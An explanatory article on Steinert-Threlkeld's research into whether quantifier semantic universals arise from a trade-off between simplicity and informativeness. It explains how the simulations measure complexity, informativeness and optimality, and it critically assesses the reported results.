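# Shane Steinert-Threlkeld on quantifiers and the trade-off between simplicity and informativeness

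## What quantifiers are and what there is to explain

Quantifiers are the meanings of expressions such as "every", "some", "most" and "at least three", which speakers use to state how many things of some kind, or what share of them, fit a description. An enormous number of such meanings are logically possible, but natural languages have words for very few of them. For example, English speakers need several words to express "an even number of", and linguists know of no language that has a single word for it, although such a word would be easy to define.

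Linguists call a property a semantic universal if they think the meanings of all words of some kind share it in every language. Some of the best-known proposed universals are about quantifiers. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a linguist at the University of Washington, has argued that these universals may be by-products of two general pressures on languages, to be simple and to be informative.

### Determiners, models and quantifiers

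A determiner is a word or phrase that combines with a noun to form a noun phrase, like "every" in "every person". "All", "few" and "five" are also determiners, as are longer expressions like "all but five" and "fewer than three". *Quantifiers in Natural Language* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021) describes their meanings using the framework that *Generalized quantifiers and natural language* (Barwise and Cooper, 1981) brought into linguistics from logic.

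Take the sentence "Every person is happy". Its truth depends on three sets: the set M of all the objects under discussion, the set A of those that are people, and the set B of those that are happy. A model is a situation described by these sets, written ⟨M, A, B⟩. The quantifier that a determiner expresses is the set of all models in which the determiner gives a true sentence:

- "every" is the set of models in which A ⊆ B
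- "at most 3" is the set of models in which |A ∩ B| ≤ 3
- "most" is the set of models in which |A ∩ B| > |A \ B|

The first line covers the models in which every member of A is also in B. In the other two, the bars mean the number of members in a set, A ∩ B is the set of things in both A and B, and A \ B is the set of things in A but not in B. So "Most people are happy" is true when more people are happy than not.

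On this definition any set of models is a quantifier, so the number of quantifiers grows very fast with the number of objects in M. If M has two objects, each can be in A only, in B only, in both or in neither, which makes 16 models. A quantifier can include or leave out each of the 16, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, quantifiers. With three objects there are about 18 quintillion.

### Monotonicity, conservativity and quantity

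Monotonicity concerns whether a true sentence stays true when its predicate becomes more general or more specific. "Many scientists program in Python" entails "Many scientists program", and the inference works for any noun and any two predicates where the second covers everything the first does. "Many" is therefore upward monotone, meaning that if ⟨M, A, B⟩ belongs to the quantifier and B′ contains all of B, then ⟨M, A, B′⟩ belongs to it too. "Few" is downward monotone because the inference runs the other way, from "Few scientists program" to "Few scientists program in Python". A quantifier is monotone if it is either upward or downward monotone.

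"At least 6 or at most 2" is neither upward nor downward monotone. If four scientists program, two of them in Python, then "At least 6 or at most 2 scientists program in Python" is true but "At least 6 or at most 2 scientists program" is false, so the quantifier is not upward monotone. If seven scientists program, four of them in Python, the first sentence is false and the second is true, so the quantifier is not downward monotone. "An even number of" is still further from being monotone, because the truth value of a sentence with it changes with each additional scientist who programs.

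A quantifier's monotonicity can differ between the noun and the predicate. "All" is upward monotone in the predicate but downward monotone in the noun (if all animals sleep, all dogs sleep), while "most" is upward monotone in the predicate and not monotone in the noun. The universal discussed here concerns the predicate.

Conservativity captures the intuition that a sentence of the form "Every student passed" is about students and nobody else. A quantifier is conservative if replacing B with A ∩ B never changes the truth value, that is, if ⟨M, A, B⟩ belongs to it exactly when ⟨M, A, A ∩ B⟩ does. "Every student passed" means the same as "Every student is a student who passed", and the same goes for "most". Steinert-Threlkeld contrasts these with an invented determiner, "equi". "Equi students are at the park" would mean that the number of students equals the number of people at the park. If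 there are ten students, and ten people at the park, of whom four are students, the sentence is true. But "Equi students are students at the park" is false, because there are ten students and only four of them are at the park, so "equi" is not conservative.

A quantifier has the third property, quantity, if the truth of a sentence containing it depends only on how many objects are in each of the four zones of a model (A ∩ B, A \ B, B \ A and the rest of M), not on which objects they are or their order. "At least three" has this property, because reordering a line of people doesn't affect whether "At least three people in the line are tall" is true. "The first three" lacks it, because "The first three people in the line are tall" can change from true to false when two people swap places, even though the number of people in each zone stays the same.

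Together the three properties exclude almost all quantifiers. In the world of two objects, conservativity makes it irrelevant whether an object outside A is in B. Each object is then either outside A, in A but not B, or in both, which gives nine cases and 2^9 = 512 quantifiers out of the original 65,536. If quantity holds as well, only the sizes of A and A ∩ B matter, which leaves six cases and 64 quantifiers, of which 40 are monotone.

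### The universals, and the trouble with "simple"

Barwise and Cooper proposed both monotonicity and conservativity as universals. Under their monotonicity constraint, recorded as *Universal 1203* in the Universals Archive, simple noun phrases can express only monotone quantifiers or conjunctions of monotone quantifiers. They doubted that any language has a basic determiner meaning "an even number of" or "exactly three or exactly five". The linguists Edward Keenan and Jonathan Stavi made the claim about quantity later, in 1986. In Steinert-Threlkeld's version of the universals, all simple determiners, roughly those that would have their own dictionary entry, are monotone and conservative.

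Without the word "simple", the monotonicity universal would be false, since "an even number of" is also an English determiner. But nobody has settled which determiners count as simple. Steinert-Threlkeld counts any determiner that consists of a single morpheme (a smallest meaningful unit). He has to leave open whether some others are simple too, because "most" arguably has more than one morpheme, and some linguists think the same of "no" and "few". Under a strict definition, the universal might not cover some of the most common determiners. A looser definition needs another reason to exclude "an even number of", and it gives a defender of the universal some room to reclassify a counterexample as complex. The definition therefore affects exactly how strong the universal is, though not whether it holds in the clear cases.

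Whether all determiners are conservative depends on whether "only" is a determiner, as Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) point out in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*. "Only students passed" is false if a teacher passed, but "Only students are students who passed" cannot be false, so "only" is not conservative. Linguists often claim that all determiners, including long phrases, are conservative, which is one reason to wonder whether conservativity is a fact about vocabulary.

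If the numeral "five" means exactly five, it is not monotone, because "Five people are happy" becomes false when a sixth person is happy or when one of the five no longer is. Barwise and Cooper's clause about conjunctions covers this case, since "exactly five" is the conjunction of "at least five" and "at most five". The clause still excludes "an even number of", because an upward monotone condition joined to a downward monotone one can only pick out an unbroken range of numbers. Steinert-Threlkeld drops the clause in the 2021 paper because many theorists take a bare "five" to mean at least five. In the 2026 book, he and Szymanik mention a harder case, the Polish "kilka", a simple word usually glossed as "between three and nine". As far as they know, nobody has tested whether the upper limit is part of the word's meaning or something listeners infer. If it is part of the meaning, "kilka"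 violates the strict universal but satisfies Barwise and Cooper's version.

### The efficient communication hypothesis

Languages may have such universals because the meanings that satisfy them are easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2020) defend this explanation for quantifiers and colour terms in *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*. The efficient communication hypothesis instead explains universals by how languages are used.

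Posdijk (2019) illustrates the trade-off between simplicity and informativeness with two imaginary languages in *The influence of the simplicity/informativeness trade-off on the sematic typology of quantifiers*. The first has a separate word for every piece of information people might want to convey, including one for the red coffee cup on the table in a particular study room. Its speakers never misunderstand each other, but they need an infinite vocabulary. The second has only the word "everything", which takes almost no effort to store but is useless for communication.

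No language can be as simple as the second and as informative as the first, but some languages make a better compromise than others. One language does better than another if it is both simpler and more informative. The languages that no other language beats in this way form the Pareto frontier, a term from the mathematics of optimization. The frontier runs from very simple, vague languages to complex, exact ones, so two languages on it can differ a great deal.

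In 2021, Steinert-Threlkeld proposed that natural languages should lie on or near this frontier. In the 2026 book, the hypothesis is that languages on or near the frontier, whether or not anyone speaks them, have expressions that satisfy semantic universals. Explaining a universal seems to require both claims. If real languages were efficient but many equally efficient possible languages had a word for "an even number of", efficiency would not explain why no real language has one.

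### From kinship terms to quantifiers

The method for testing the hypothesis follows a study of words for relatives, *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles* (Kemp and Regier, 2012). Kemp and Regier took two family trees, one around a woman and one around a man, with 56 relatives in all. A kinship system divides these relatives into categories, which can be done in about 10^55 ways. For real systems, they used a survey by the anthropologist George Murdock, with complete data for 487 languages.

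Kemp and Regier measured the complexity of a system by the smallest number of rules that define all its terms from a few basic concepts, such as PARENT and FEMALE. "Mother" takes one rule (a parent who is female), and "grandmother" takes another (the mother of a parent). The English system needs 15 rules, and that of Northern Paiute, an indigenous language of the western United States, needs 24. They weighed this complexity against the information that a listener still lacks after hearing a term. "My grandmother" leaves two candidates, and if both are equally likely, the listener lacks one bit. They averaged the missing information over all the relatives, weighting each by how often people mention such a relative in English and German texts.

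Northern Paiute is more informative than English but less simple, so neither is better on both measures. Kemp and Regier plotted real systems against a large sample of possible ones, and most of the real systems lay close to the frontier. Real systems also usually did better than versions of themselves in which the researchers had swapped labels between parts of the family tree. Some known regularities followed from the analysis too. For example, languages are more likely to have several words for siblings than for a parent's siblings, which makes sense if people talk about close relatives more often. Ideally, monotonicity could be explained in the same way, as a specific universal that follows from general pressures. The study assumes that people need to mention a given relative equally often in every culture, and Posdijk makes the fair criticism that its graphs are convincing but come without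 a statistical test.

Other researchers extended the approach to colours, containers and numerals. Quantifiers were a harder test because determiners are function words. A researcher can list the people that a content word like "brother" might pick out, but "all" refers to nothing by itself and contributes to meaning only inside a sentence. The listener therefore has to guess a whole situation, and it is much less obvious what the basic concepts are or how to score a guess that is nearly right. Researchers also could not directly compare real and possible languages, because nobody had compiled the quantifier systems of a large number of languages as Murdock had for kinship systems.

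Wouter Posdijk made the first attempt in his master's thesis in logic, which he defended at the University of Amsterdam in June 2019 with Steinert-Threlkeld as his supervisor. He reported that languages made up of natural quantifiers do better on the trade-off than random ones, and that monotonicity is associated with optimality. The first publication, *Quantifiers in natural language optimize the simplicity/informativeness trade-off*, followed that December at the Amsterdam Colloquium, a conference on language and logic. Steinert-Threlkeld is its sole author, but he states in the opening footnote that the results originate in the thesis and that Posdijk preferred to stay out of the publication to concentrate on a career in electronic music.

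The 2021 paper, published in *Entropy* and again written by Steinert-Threlkeld alone, repeats the main simulation and adds a second one on monotonicity and conservativity. Jakub Szymanik sat on Posdijk's thesis committee, and Steinert-Threlkeld thanks him in both papers. Szymanik contributed to the research programme by co-writing related studies on ease of learning and on indefinite pronouns such as "someone" and "anyone", and the November 2026 book in which he and Steinert-Threlkeld bring the whole body of work together.

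## How simplicity, informativeness and optimality are measured

Posdijk's thesis and Steinert-Threlkeld's 2019 and 2021 papers score languages in almost the same way. A language in these simulations is a set of one to ten quantifiers. Each language is scored for complexity and informativeness. A third score, optimality, measures how close this combination comes to the best that any language can achieve.

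### Complexity

Steinert-Threlkeld assumes that people represent meanings in something like a logical language, which philosophers and psychologists call a language of thought. The longer the formula a quantifier needs in this language, the more complex the quantifier is. Formulas contain the sets A and B, some numbers and these operators:

- Boolean: ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not)
- set-theoretic: ∩ (what two sets share), ∪ (everything in either set), ⊂ (is a subset of), |·| (the number of members)
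- numeric: /, +, −, >, =, %

In the thesis, the minus sign stands for both subtraction and set difference, so A − B means A \ B when A and B are sets.

"Every" needs only one operator, because A ⊂ B expresses it. "Most" needs five, because |A ∩ B| > |A − B| contains ∩, −, > and two counts of members. What matters is the shortest formula, which is not always the obvious one. The natural way to write "no" is |A ∩ B| = 0, with three operators, but A ⊂ A − B means the same and has only two. (If all of A lies within the part of A that is outside B, then no member of A is in B.)

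To find the shortest formulas, Steinert-Threlkeld had a computer list every formula with up to 12 operators and check whether each one is true in each model with up to ten objects. If two formulas agree in all these models, they are treated as expressing the same quantifier, and only the shorter one is kept. The search produced 279,120 distinct quantifiers.

A world of ten objects has more than a million models. To save memory, Steinert-Threlkeld recorded only how many objects each of the four zones contains, which leaves 286 models of ten objects, or 1,001 of ten or fewer. Every quantifier in the simulations therefore has the property of quantity, and no formula can express "the first three". The grammar also lacks a symbol for M, so the truth of a sentence cannot depend on how many objects lie outside both A and B. Posdijk notes that this builds in another proposed universal, extensionality.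 The artificial languages thus resemble natural ones in two respects from the start. They are also fairly simple, because the search keeps only quantifiers with short formulas, out of the roughly 10^86 that 286 models allow.

The complexity of a language is the sum of the complexities of its quantifiers, divided by ten, the maximum number of words. Steinert-Threlkeld says this score ranges from 0 to 1, but under the formula he prints, ten quantifiers with 12 operators each would score 12, so the simulation must have scaled the numbers further.

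The complexities printed in Posdijk's thesis for three example languages suggest how complexity was calculated. They fit a count of each quantifier's levels (how deeply its operators are nested) divided by six, but not a count of its operators. One of the languages has six quantifiers, three with four levels and three with three. That makes 21 levels in total, and 21/6 divided by ten gives the printed value of 0.35. Counting operators on the same scale would give 0.40.

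If the published simulations used the same method, "most" is simpler than its operator count suggests. Its two counts of members sit side by side, so it has only three levels, the same as "at least three" (|A ∩ B| > 2). The papers list the operator % without defining it, but in programming it usually gives the remainder of a division. If it does here, "an even number of" is |A ∩ B| % 2 = 0, which has four operators, one fewer than "most", but four levels, one more. "An even number of", the standard example of a meaning that languages avoid, could therefore count as simpler or more complex than the very common "most", depending on how the program measured length.

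### Why the unit is a whole language

Posdijk first looked for a trade-off among individual words. He compared eight English determiners ("all", "both", "the", "most", "a", "many", "no" and "neither") with large numbers of computer-generated quantifiers. Because the choice of operators greatly affects complexity, he used three grammars: one without the Boolean operators, one with them, and one with extra ready-made operators such as "is empty". He also ran a version with presuppositions, in which "both", for example, requires A to have exactly two members.

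To measure informativeness, Posdijk defined a word's communicative cost as the share of models in which it is true. He could not treat each word as a language of its own, because every one-word language scores the same if the listener has to guess the exact model. The speaker can use a word more often if it is true in more models, but the listener then has more models to choose from, and the two effects cancel out.

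He found no Pareto frontier under any of the grammars, with or without presuppositions. Quantifiers of every degree of informativeness were available, especially at higher complexity, and the English words were "not even remotely optimized with respect to complexity".

A single word can be specific without being complex. The formula |A ∩ B| = 10 is as short as |A ∩ B| > 0, but in a world of ten objects the first is true in only one of the 286 models, while the second is true in 220. A speaker whose only word had the first meaning could almost never use it. Only a measure of how well a whole language covers the situations people want to describe captures this drawback. Posdijk also suspected that his measure of complexity was inaccurate, and that the number of words in a language might matter more than the complexity of each.

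### Informativeness

The measure for whole languages imagines a simple game. A speaker has a model M in mind and utters a quantifier Q from the language L, and a listener guesses a model M′. Informativeness is the listener's average score:

I(L) = Σ_M P(M) · Σ_{Q∈L} P(Q|M) · Σ_{M′∈Q} P(M′|Q) · u(M′, M)

P(M) is the probability that the speaker needs to convey M, which is the same for all models. P(Q|M) is the probability that the speaker chooses Q to convey M. The speaker picks at random among the quantifiers that are true in M, so if there are three, each has a probability of one third. P(M′|Q) is the probability that the listener guesses M′ after hearing Q. The listener also picks at random, from all the models in which Q is true. u(M′, M) is the utility of the guess, from 0 to 1.

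A guess can be wrong but close, so the utility is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the two models. This distance is the number of objects the guess is missing from each of the four zones, compared with the speaker's model, added up. Suppose the speaker's model has 3, 4, 2 and 1 objects in A \ B, A ∩ B, B \ A and the rest of M, and the guess has 2, 4, 3 and 1. Moving one object from B \ A to A \ B would correct the guess, so d is 1 and the utility is 1/2.

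In a small example, A has two members, B contains none, one or both of them, and nothing else exists. This gives three models. The utility is 1 for a correct guess, 1/2 for a guess that is off by one and 1/3 for a guess that is off by two. The table gives the expected score for each model and the average of these scores, which is the informativeness of the language.

| Words in the language | None in B | One in B | Both in B | Informativeness |
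|---|---|---|---|---|
| one word that is always true | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| "some" | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "some", "no" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| "some", "no", "every" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| "no", "some but not all", "every" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A language whose only quantifier is "some" scores lower than one whose only quantifier conveys nothing. When no member of A is in B, a speaker with only "some" has no true word to use and scores zero. A listener who hears the empty word can still guess, and even a wrong guess scores above zero. Adding "no" to "some" gives the speaker a true word for this case.

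Adding "every" helps less than one might expect. The word identifies its model exactly, but "some" is also true there, so a speaker who picks at random between the two uses "every" only half the time. Because of such overlap, adding a word can even make a language less informative. If the last language in the table gained a word that is always true, its score would fall from 1 to 0.81.

In the full simulations, no language comes near a perfect score, because ten words cannot separate hundreds of models. Posdijk lists three languages that no other language in one of his samples beats. The one with three quantifiers has a complexity of 0.15 and a communicative cost of 0.773, and the one with ten has a complexity of 0.566 and a cost of 0.748. Seven more words improve informativeness by only 0.025. Scores are low partly because the listener must also guess how many objects outside A are in B.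 A conservative quantifier carries no information about that, so a language with only conservative quantifiers could never score 1, however many it had.

If models can differ in size, as they do in the published description, the distance is flawed because it counts objects missing from the guess but not surplus ones. If the speaker has in mind a model with one object, which is in both A and B, and the listener guesses a model with ten such objects, the guess gets the maximum score because nothing is missing. The thesis avoids this problem because every model has ten objects, so a surplus in one zone always means a shortfall in another. The published simulations developed from the thesis and may have kept the fixed size, in which case only the description is wrong.

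### Optimality

Steinert-Threlkeld places each language on a graph with communicative cost on one axis and complexity on the other, and measures the straight-line distance d to the nearest point on the Pareto frontier P:

optimality(L) = 1 − min_{L′∈P} d(L, L′) / √2

The longest distance in a square with sides of length 1 is √2, so dividing by √2 keeps optimality between 0 and 1. The 2019 paper omits this division from the formula, which changes the scores but not their order. Posdijk uses the distance itself, so lower numbers are better in his results.

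Nobody can calculate the true frontier. With 279,120 quantifiers there are about 8 × 10^47 languages of up to ten words, and a random sample is likely to miss the best ones. Both authors therefore estimate the frontier with an evolutionary algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Generate a pool of random languages (2,000 in the thesis).
2. Select the languages that no other language in the pool beats on both measures.
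3. Give each of these an equal number of offspring, enough to refill the pool. Each offspring is a copy of its parent with one to three random mutations, which add, remove or swap a quantifier.
4. Repeat the selection and mutation for a fixed number of generations.
5. Combine the final pool with the languages that the simulation is meant to test, keep the unbeaten ones and join them with straight lines.

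The lines are there because the algorithm finds only scattered points. Without them, a language halfway between two distant points on the frontier would look far from optimal.

The algorithm stops after a set number of generations, whether or not the frontier is still improving, so the estimate may fall short of the true frontier. Posdijk argues that this does little harm because a language closer to the estimated frontier is also closer to the true one. That is reasonable if the estimate falls short by about the same amount everywhere. If it falls further short for large languages, for example, those languages will score better than they should.

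A more basic problem is that the distance treats a difference of 0.1 in complexity as equal to a difference of 0.1 in communicative cost, although the two have no common unit. Dividing complexity by 20 instead of 10 would halve all differences in complexity and might change which of two languages is closer to the frontier. In the 2019 paper, Steinert-Threlkeld reports that the main result seemed robust "on quick inspection" to choices such as the operators, the size of the models and the settings of the algorithm, but adds that a more detailed analysis would be welcome.

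### The choice of grammar

All operators contribute equally to complexity, but Posdijk himself doubts whether % should add as much complexity as ∩. Steinert-Threlkeld suggests estimating the operators' weights from experiments on how people learn.

Mollica (2024), in *A note on complexity in efficient communication analyses of semantic typology*, argues that the choice of grammar hardly matters for whether a language is near-optimal. If two grammars can both express every meaning in a domain, a fixed set of instructions translates formulas of one into the other, so their lengths differ by at most a constant, which the optimization can ignore. This argument is weaker for quantifiers. The constant is negligible when descriptions are long, but no formula here has more than 12 operators, and the translation instructions could easily be longer than that. Mollica also accepts that changing the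 grammar can reverse which of two concepts is more complex.

Other evidence suggests that the definition of complexity does matter. In *Quantifiers satisfying semantic universals have shorter minimal description length*, Van de Pol and colleagues (2023) measured complexity both by the length of the shortest formula and by an approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Quantifiers that satisfy the universals were simpler by formula length. By approximate Kolmogorov complexity, monotone quantifiers were also simpler, but the results for quantity and conservativity were not robust.

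### Need and literal speakers

The simulations also assume that people need to describe every model equally often. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because each model lists only the sizes of the zones. The simulations treat a model with all ten objects in A ∩ B as being as likely as one with zones of 3, 3, 2 and 2, even though there is only one way to arrange the objects for the first and there are 25,200 ways for the second.

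Different needs can reverse a ranking. In the small world above, the empty word scored higher than "some" alone when all three models were equally common. Suppose instead that the model in which no member of A is in B occurs one time in ten, and the other two are equally common. If the listener still guesses at random, "some" alone scores 0.68 and the empty word 0.64. Kemp and Regier estimated needs from texts for kinship terms, but this is much harder for quantifiers, because a text that contains "most" doesn't usually show how many objects were in each zone.

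The assumption that speakers and listeners are literal seems to me the most consequential one for quantifiers, as natural determiners overlap so much.

A real speaker who knows that every student passed will normally say "every" rather than choose at random between "some" and "every". A listener who hears "some" will usually conclude "not all", an inference linguists call a scalar implicature.

In the small world, the language with "some", "no" and "every" scores 0.875 for informativeness when speakers are literal, while the language with "no", "some but not all" and "every" scores 1. The second language is more complex, because "some but not all" takes five operators and "some" takes three, so neither language is better on both measures. But if speakers always choose the most specific true word and listeners expect them to, the first language also scores 1. It is then equally informative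 and simpler, so the language with the non-monotone word "some but not all" is no longer on the frontier.

Posdijk expected that having speakers and listeners reason about each other would favour natural languages. Evidence from other kinds of words is mixed on how much this reasoning changes the results. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that the results for indefinite pronouns hold whether or not speakers reason this way. But for gradable adjectives such as "tall", they cite a 2018 study by Schouwstra in which simplicity and accuracy alone favoured mostly non-monotone meanings, and monotone ones prevailed only when speakers and listeners reasoned about each other.

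### Measures from information theory

Steinert-Threlkeld mentions two other ways to measure informativeness. Conditional entropy, H(M|Q), is the number of bits of information the listener still lacks after hearing the quantifier. Mutual information, H(M) − H(M|Q), is the number of bits the quantifier has supplied. In the small world, the listener starts out lacking 1.58 bits. With "some" and "no", the listener still lacks 0.67 bits on average, so the words supply 0.92. Neither measure gives credit for near misses. The formula he prints for conditional entropy would also need a rule for situations that no word covers. It adds no penalty for them, so "some" alone would score as well as "some" and "no" together.

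The information bottleneck, which researchers have applied to colour terms and several other domains, also replaces the measure of complexity. It defines complexity as the mutual information between the speaker's meanings and the words, so there is no need to choose a grammar. But this measure has odd properties. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2025 study by Bruneau-Bongard, Chemla and Brochhagen, who showed that complexity often stays the same when a language gains synonyms. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) explains that complexity also can never exceed the entropy of the need distribution, however large the vocabulary becomes.

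A more troublesome property for quantifiers is that bottleneck complexity depends only on how often speakers use each word if each meaning always goes with the same word. Suppose the number of As that are Bs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A language with "an even number of" and "an odd number of" is then exactly as complex as one with "at most four" and "at least five", because each word accounts for half of all uses. Any advantage of the second language would have to come from informativeness.

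Mollica shows that the bottleneck and formula length lead to the same conclusions about near-optimality under four assumptions: each meaning always gets the same word, the speaker has one particular referent in mind, the grammar can express everything in the domain, and the listener considers everything a word covers equally likely. The quantifier simulations violate the first assumption, since a speaker who could use either "some" or "every" chooses at random.

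A direct test is to repeat an analysis with different measures. Imel, Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) did this for modals, words such as "must" and "may", in *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology*. As alternatives to formula length, they used the number of words in the language and the entropy of its vocabulary. They paired each measure of complexity with their original measure of informativeness and with the bottleneck's. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, using the bottleneck's measure of communicative cost with the original measure of complexity gave broadly similar results. The 2021 paper on quantifiers leaves alternative measures of informativeness to future work.

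## Whether more natural languages are closer to the optimum

Nobody can yet plot real quantifier systems against the frontier the way Kemp and Regier plotted kinship systems. Linguists have surveyed quantification in many languages, but Steinert-Threlkeld notes that the surveys don't establish exactly which quantifiers each language expresses with simple determiners. Even with a complete list, a researcher would still have to find a formula for each word. When Posdijk scored individual English words, for example, he had to choose a threshold for "many" and settled on more than a quarter of the As.

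The two authors built artificial languages and varied how much the quantifiers in them resemble those of natural languages. They did not score the determiners of any real language as a system.

### Quasi-natural quantifiers

The standard of resemblance comes from the *Handbook of Quantifiers in Natural Language*, two volumes of surveys that the linguists Edward Keenan and Denis Paperno edited (2012 and 2017). According to Steinert-Threlkeld, this work found that all natural language quantifiers belong to three types:

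- generalized existential quantifiers depend only on |A ∩ B|, like "at least three"
- generalized intersective quantifiers depend only on |A \ B|, like "every", which requires this number to be zero
- proportional quantifiers compare |A ∩ B| with |A \ B|, like "most"

He calls a quantifier quasi-natural if it has one of these forms. A language's degree of naturalness is the share of its quantifiers that are quasi-natural, so a language with three such quantifiers out of four has a degree of 0.75.

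In both papers, he generated 80,000 languages, 8,000 of each size from one to ten words. For a language of n words, the program first picked how many should be quasi-natural, with every number from 0 to n equally likely. It drew the others at random from the whole pool of quantifiers. The average degree of naturalness is therefore one half at every size, so a correlation between naturalness and optimality cannot result from smaller languages being more natural.

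In 2019, Steinert-Threlkeld gave a second reason for using degrees of naturalness, besides the missing catalogue. He argued that languages became more like today's as they changed, so a correlation between naturalness and efficiency would show that they also became more efficient. That argument needs evidence that earlier languages were less natural in this sense, and he offers none. If the surveys are right, every known language has a degree of 1, and only languages that nobody speaks have lower degrees.

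### The results

Posdijk began with a simpler comparison, generating 20,000 languages with only quasi-natural quantifiers and 20,000 with quantifiers drawn from the whole pool. The mean distance to the frontier was 0.0530 for the quasi-natural languages and 0.0750 for the random ones. The standard deviation was about 0.027 in each group, so the groups overlap considerably. If the distances in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly picked quasi-natural language is closer to the frontier than one picked from the other group about 72% of the time.

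With the graded design, Steinert-Threlkeld reported a regression coefficient of β = 0.30 in 2019 (t = 88.95). For 80,000 languages, these two numbers are consistent with a standardized coefficient, which equals the correlation when there is only one predictor. In 2021, he reported a correlation of 0.2516, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2444 to 0.2589. He calls this a replication, and the direction is the same, but the 2019 interval ran from 0.293 to 0.307, so sampling variation is unlikely to explain the drop. A new estimate of the frontier might explain it, but the division by √2 that he added to the definition of optimality cannot, because rescaling a variable doesn't change its correlations.

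Naturalness accounts for about 6% of the variance in optimality in the 2021 simulation (the square of their correlation). Predicting a language's optimality from its naturalness gives errors only about 3% smaller than always guessing the average. The confidence interval is narrow because the simulation used 80,000 languages, and generating more would narrow it further without making the effect larger. With 80,000 languages, any correlation above about 0.007 is statistically significant.

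The correlation across all languages can be weak even if there is a strong pattern at the frontier, which matters more for the hypothesis. Steinert-Threlkeld observes that the sampled languages on the frontier all appear to have a very high degree of naturalness. This seems to me better evidence than the correlation, but he bases the observation on the colours in a graph. The evolutionary algorithm also found parts of the frontier that his sampling missed, including the most complex and informative languages, and he does not report how natural those are.

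A band of languages at the bottom of the graph breaks the pattern, lying near the frontier despite having a naturalness of 0. Each has a single quantifier, which is not quasi-natural. A one-word language can only have a naturalness of 0 or 1, and the design produces about 4,000 with a naturalness of 0. They lie near the simple end of the frontier because one word adds little complexity, almost regardless of what it means. Steinert-Threlkeld notes that the correlation holds despite these languages and accepts that his measure is coarse. Posdijk, who saw the same crowding in his own samples, suggests that natural languages may need a minimum level of informativeness. This would add to the hypothesis, since closeness to the frontier does not by itself favour a useful vocabulary over one obscure word.

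### How natural the quasi-natural quantifiers are

Many quantifiers that are quasi-natural by the published definition are not monotone, although Steinert-Threlkeld writes that the quasi-natural quantifiers "are indeed monotone and conservative". "An even number of" and "exactly three or exactly five" both meet the definition, because their truth depends only on |A ∩ B|. In a world of ten objects, |A ∩ B| can take 11 values, and a generalized existential quantifier can be true or false for each. That gives 2^11 = 2,048 such quantifiers, of which only 22 are monotone.

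The three types cover meanings that languages express with phrases as well as with single words. Steinert-Threlkeld's own example of the existential type, "at least three", is a phrase. The monotonicity universal is about which meanings get a simple determiner, and a classification that covers both words and phrases cannot show this.

The simulations probably used a narrower set. Posdijk gives a list of formulas, which compare one of these quantities with a fixed number, using =, > or <:

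- |A ∩ B|, |A \ B| or |B \ A|, compared with an even number from 0 to 10
- the share of As that are Bs, or of Bs that are As, compared with a multiple of one tenth

The list has 120 formulas. Some are equivalent to each other or never true, and none means "an even number of". But the list includes "exactly six", which is not monotone, and "more than two Bs are not As", which is not conservative. If the published simulations kept this list, their quasi-natural quantifiers were closer to real determiners than the definition implies, but it is still wrong to say that they are all monotone and conservative.

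One of the thesis's best-scoring languages has six words from this list. If A is the set of students and B the set of people who passed, the words can be used to say that:

- exactly six students passed
- exactly four students did not pass
- more than 70% of the students passed
- less than 80% of the students passed
- exactly 60% of the people who passed are students
- exactly ten people who are not students passed

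This language has the maximum degree of naturalness, but it resembles no known language and has no word for "every", "some" or "no". Posdijk concedes that his best languages are unlikely to match any real ones, but argues that because the measures are only approximations, one should look at how general properties perform and not at the particular languages that score best. This is a fair defence of the statistics, but it means that they describe a class of formulas, and the link from this class to real vocabularies remains an assumption.

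The formulas in this class are also short. "More than six" takes three operators, while the random quantifiers can take up to 12. Each added operator multiplies the number of possible formulas, so most of the random quantifiers are probably close to that limit. Quasi-natural languages may therefore be closer to the frontier mostly because they are simpler. A comparison with random quantifiers of the same length would show whether anything else contributes, but neither author reports one. Steinert-Threlkeld allows that simplicity alone might explain quantifiers.

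A language can be closer to the frontier than random languages are without being optimal. Posdijk makes this distinction and concludes only that natural languages are "optimized" to some extent. In his comparison, restricting the vocabulary to quasi-natural quantifiers reduces the average distance to the frontier by only 29%.

### Pronouns and modals

Two later studies tested the hypothesis on function words, using inventories from real languages. In *Indefinite Pronouns Optimize the Simplicity/Informativeness Trade-Off*, Denić, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2022) used data on 40 languages collected by the linguist Martin Haspelmath. They distinguished six uses of indefinite pronouns, such as referring to a specific person the speaker can identify, or to nobody. English covers all six with "someone", "anyone" and "no one", for a total complexity of 4. Russian has seven pronouns and a total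 complexity of 16.

In their preprint, Denić and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial languages with one to seven pronouns each. The pronouns in these languages overlapped in meaning far more than real ones do (an average overlap score of 7.1, against 0.68). Overlap lowers informativeness, so the real languages would have been closer to the frontier for what they call "an uninteresting reason". To make the comparison fair, they kept only 479 artificial languages, chosen so that the group matched the real languages in average overlap and in how many of the six uses they cover. The real languages were still much closer to the frontier, at a mean distance of 0.48 against 1.55. The quantifier simulations have no control of this kind.

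In a second experiment, they compared artificial languages that satisfy Haspelmath's universals, which restrict the uses that one pronoun can combine, with artificial languages that need not. The first group, whose pronouns are all of a natural kind, was closer to the frontier on average, at a distance of 1.61 compared with 2.26. But it was still more than three times as far from the frontier as real languages, partly because its pronouns overlapped more. If the same is true of quantifiers, a proxy based on kinds of meaning could make real languages look less efficient than they are.

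Research on modals such as "must" also began with a proxy for naturalness. In the 2022 thesis *Modals in Natural Language Optimize the Simplicity/Informativeness Trade-Off*, Imel used two proposed universals to generate artificial languages with varying degrees of "quasi-naturalness", and found that one of them picked out the optimal languages. But both universals have exceptions, in Washo and Koryak, so a proxy can do well in a simulation and still be wrong about real languages.

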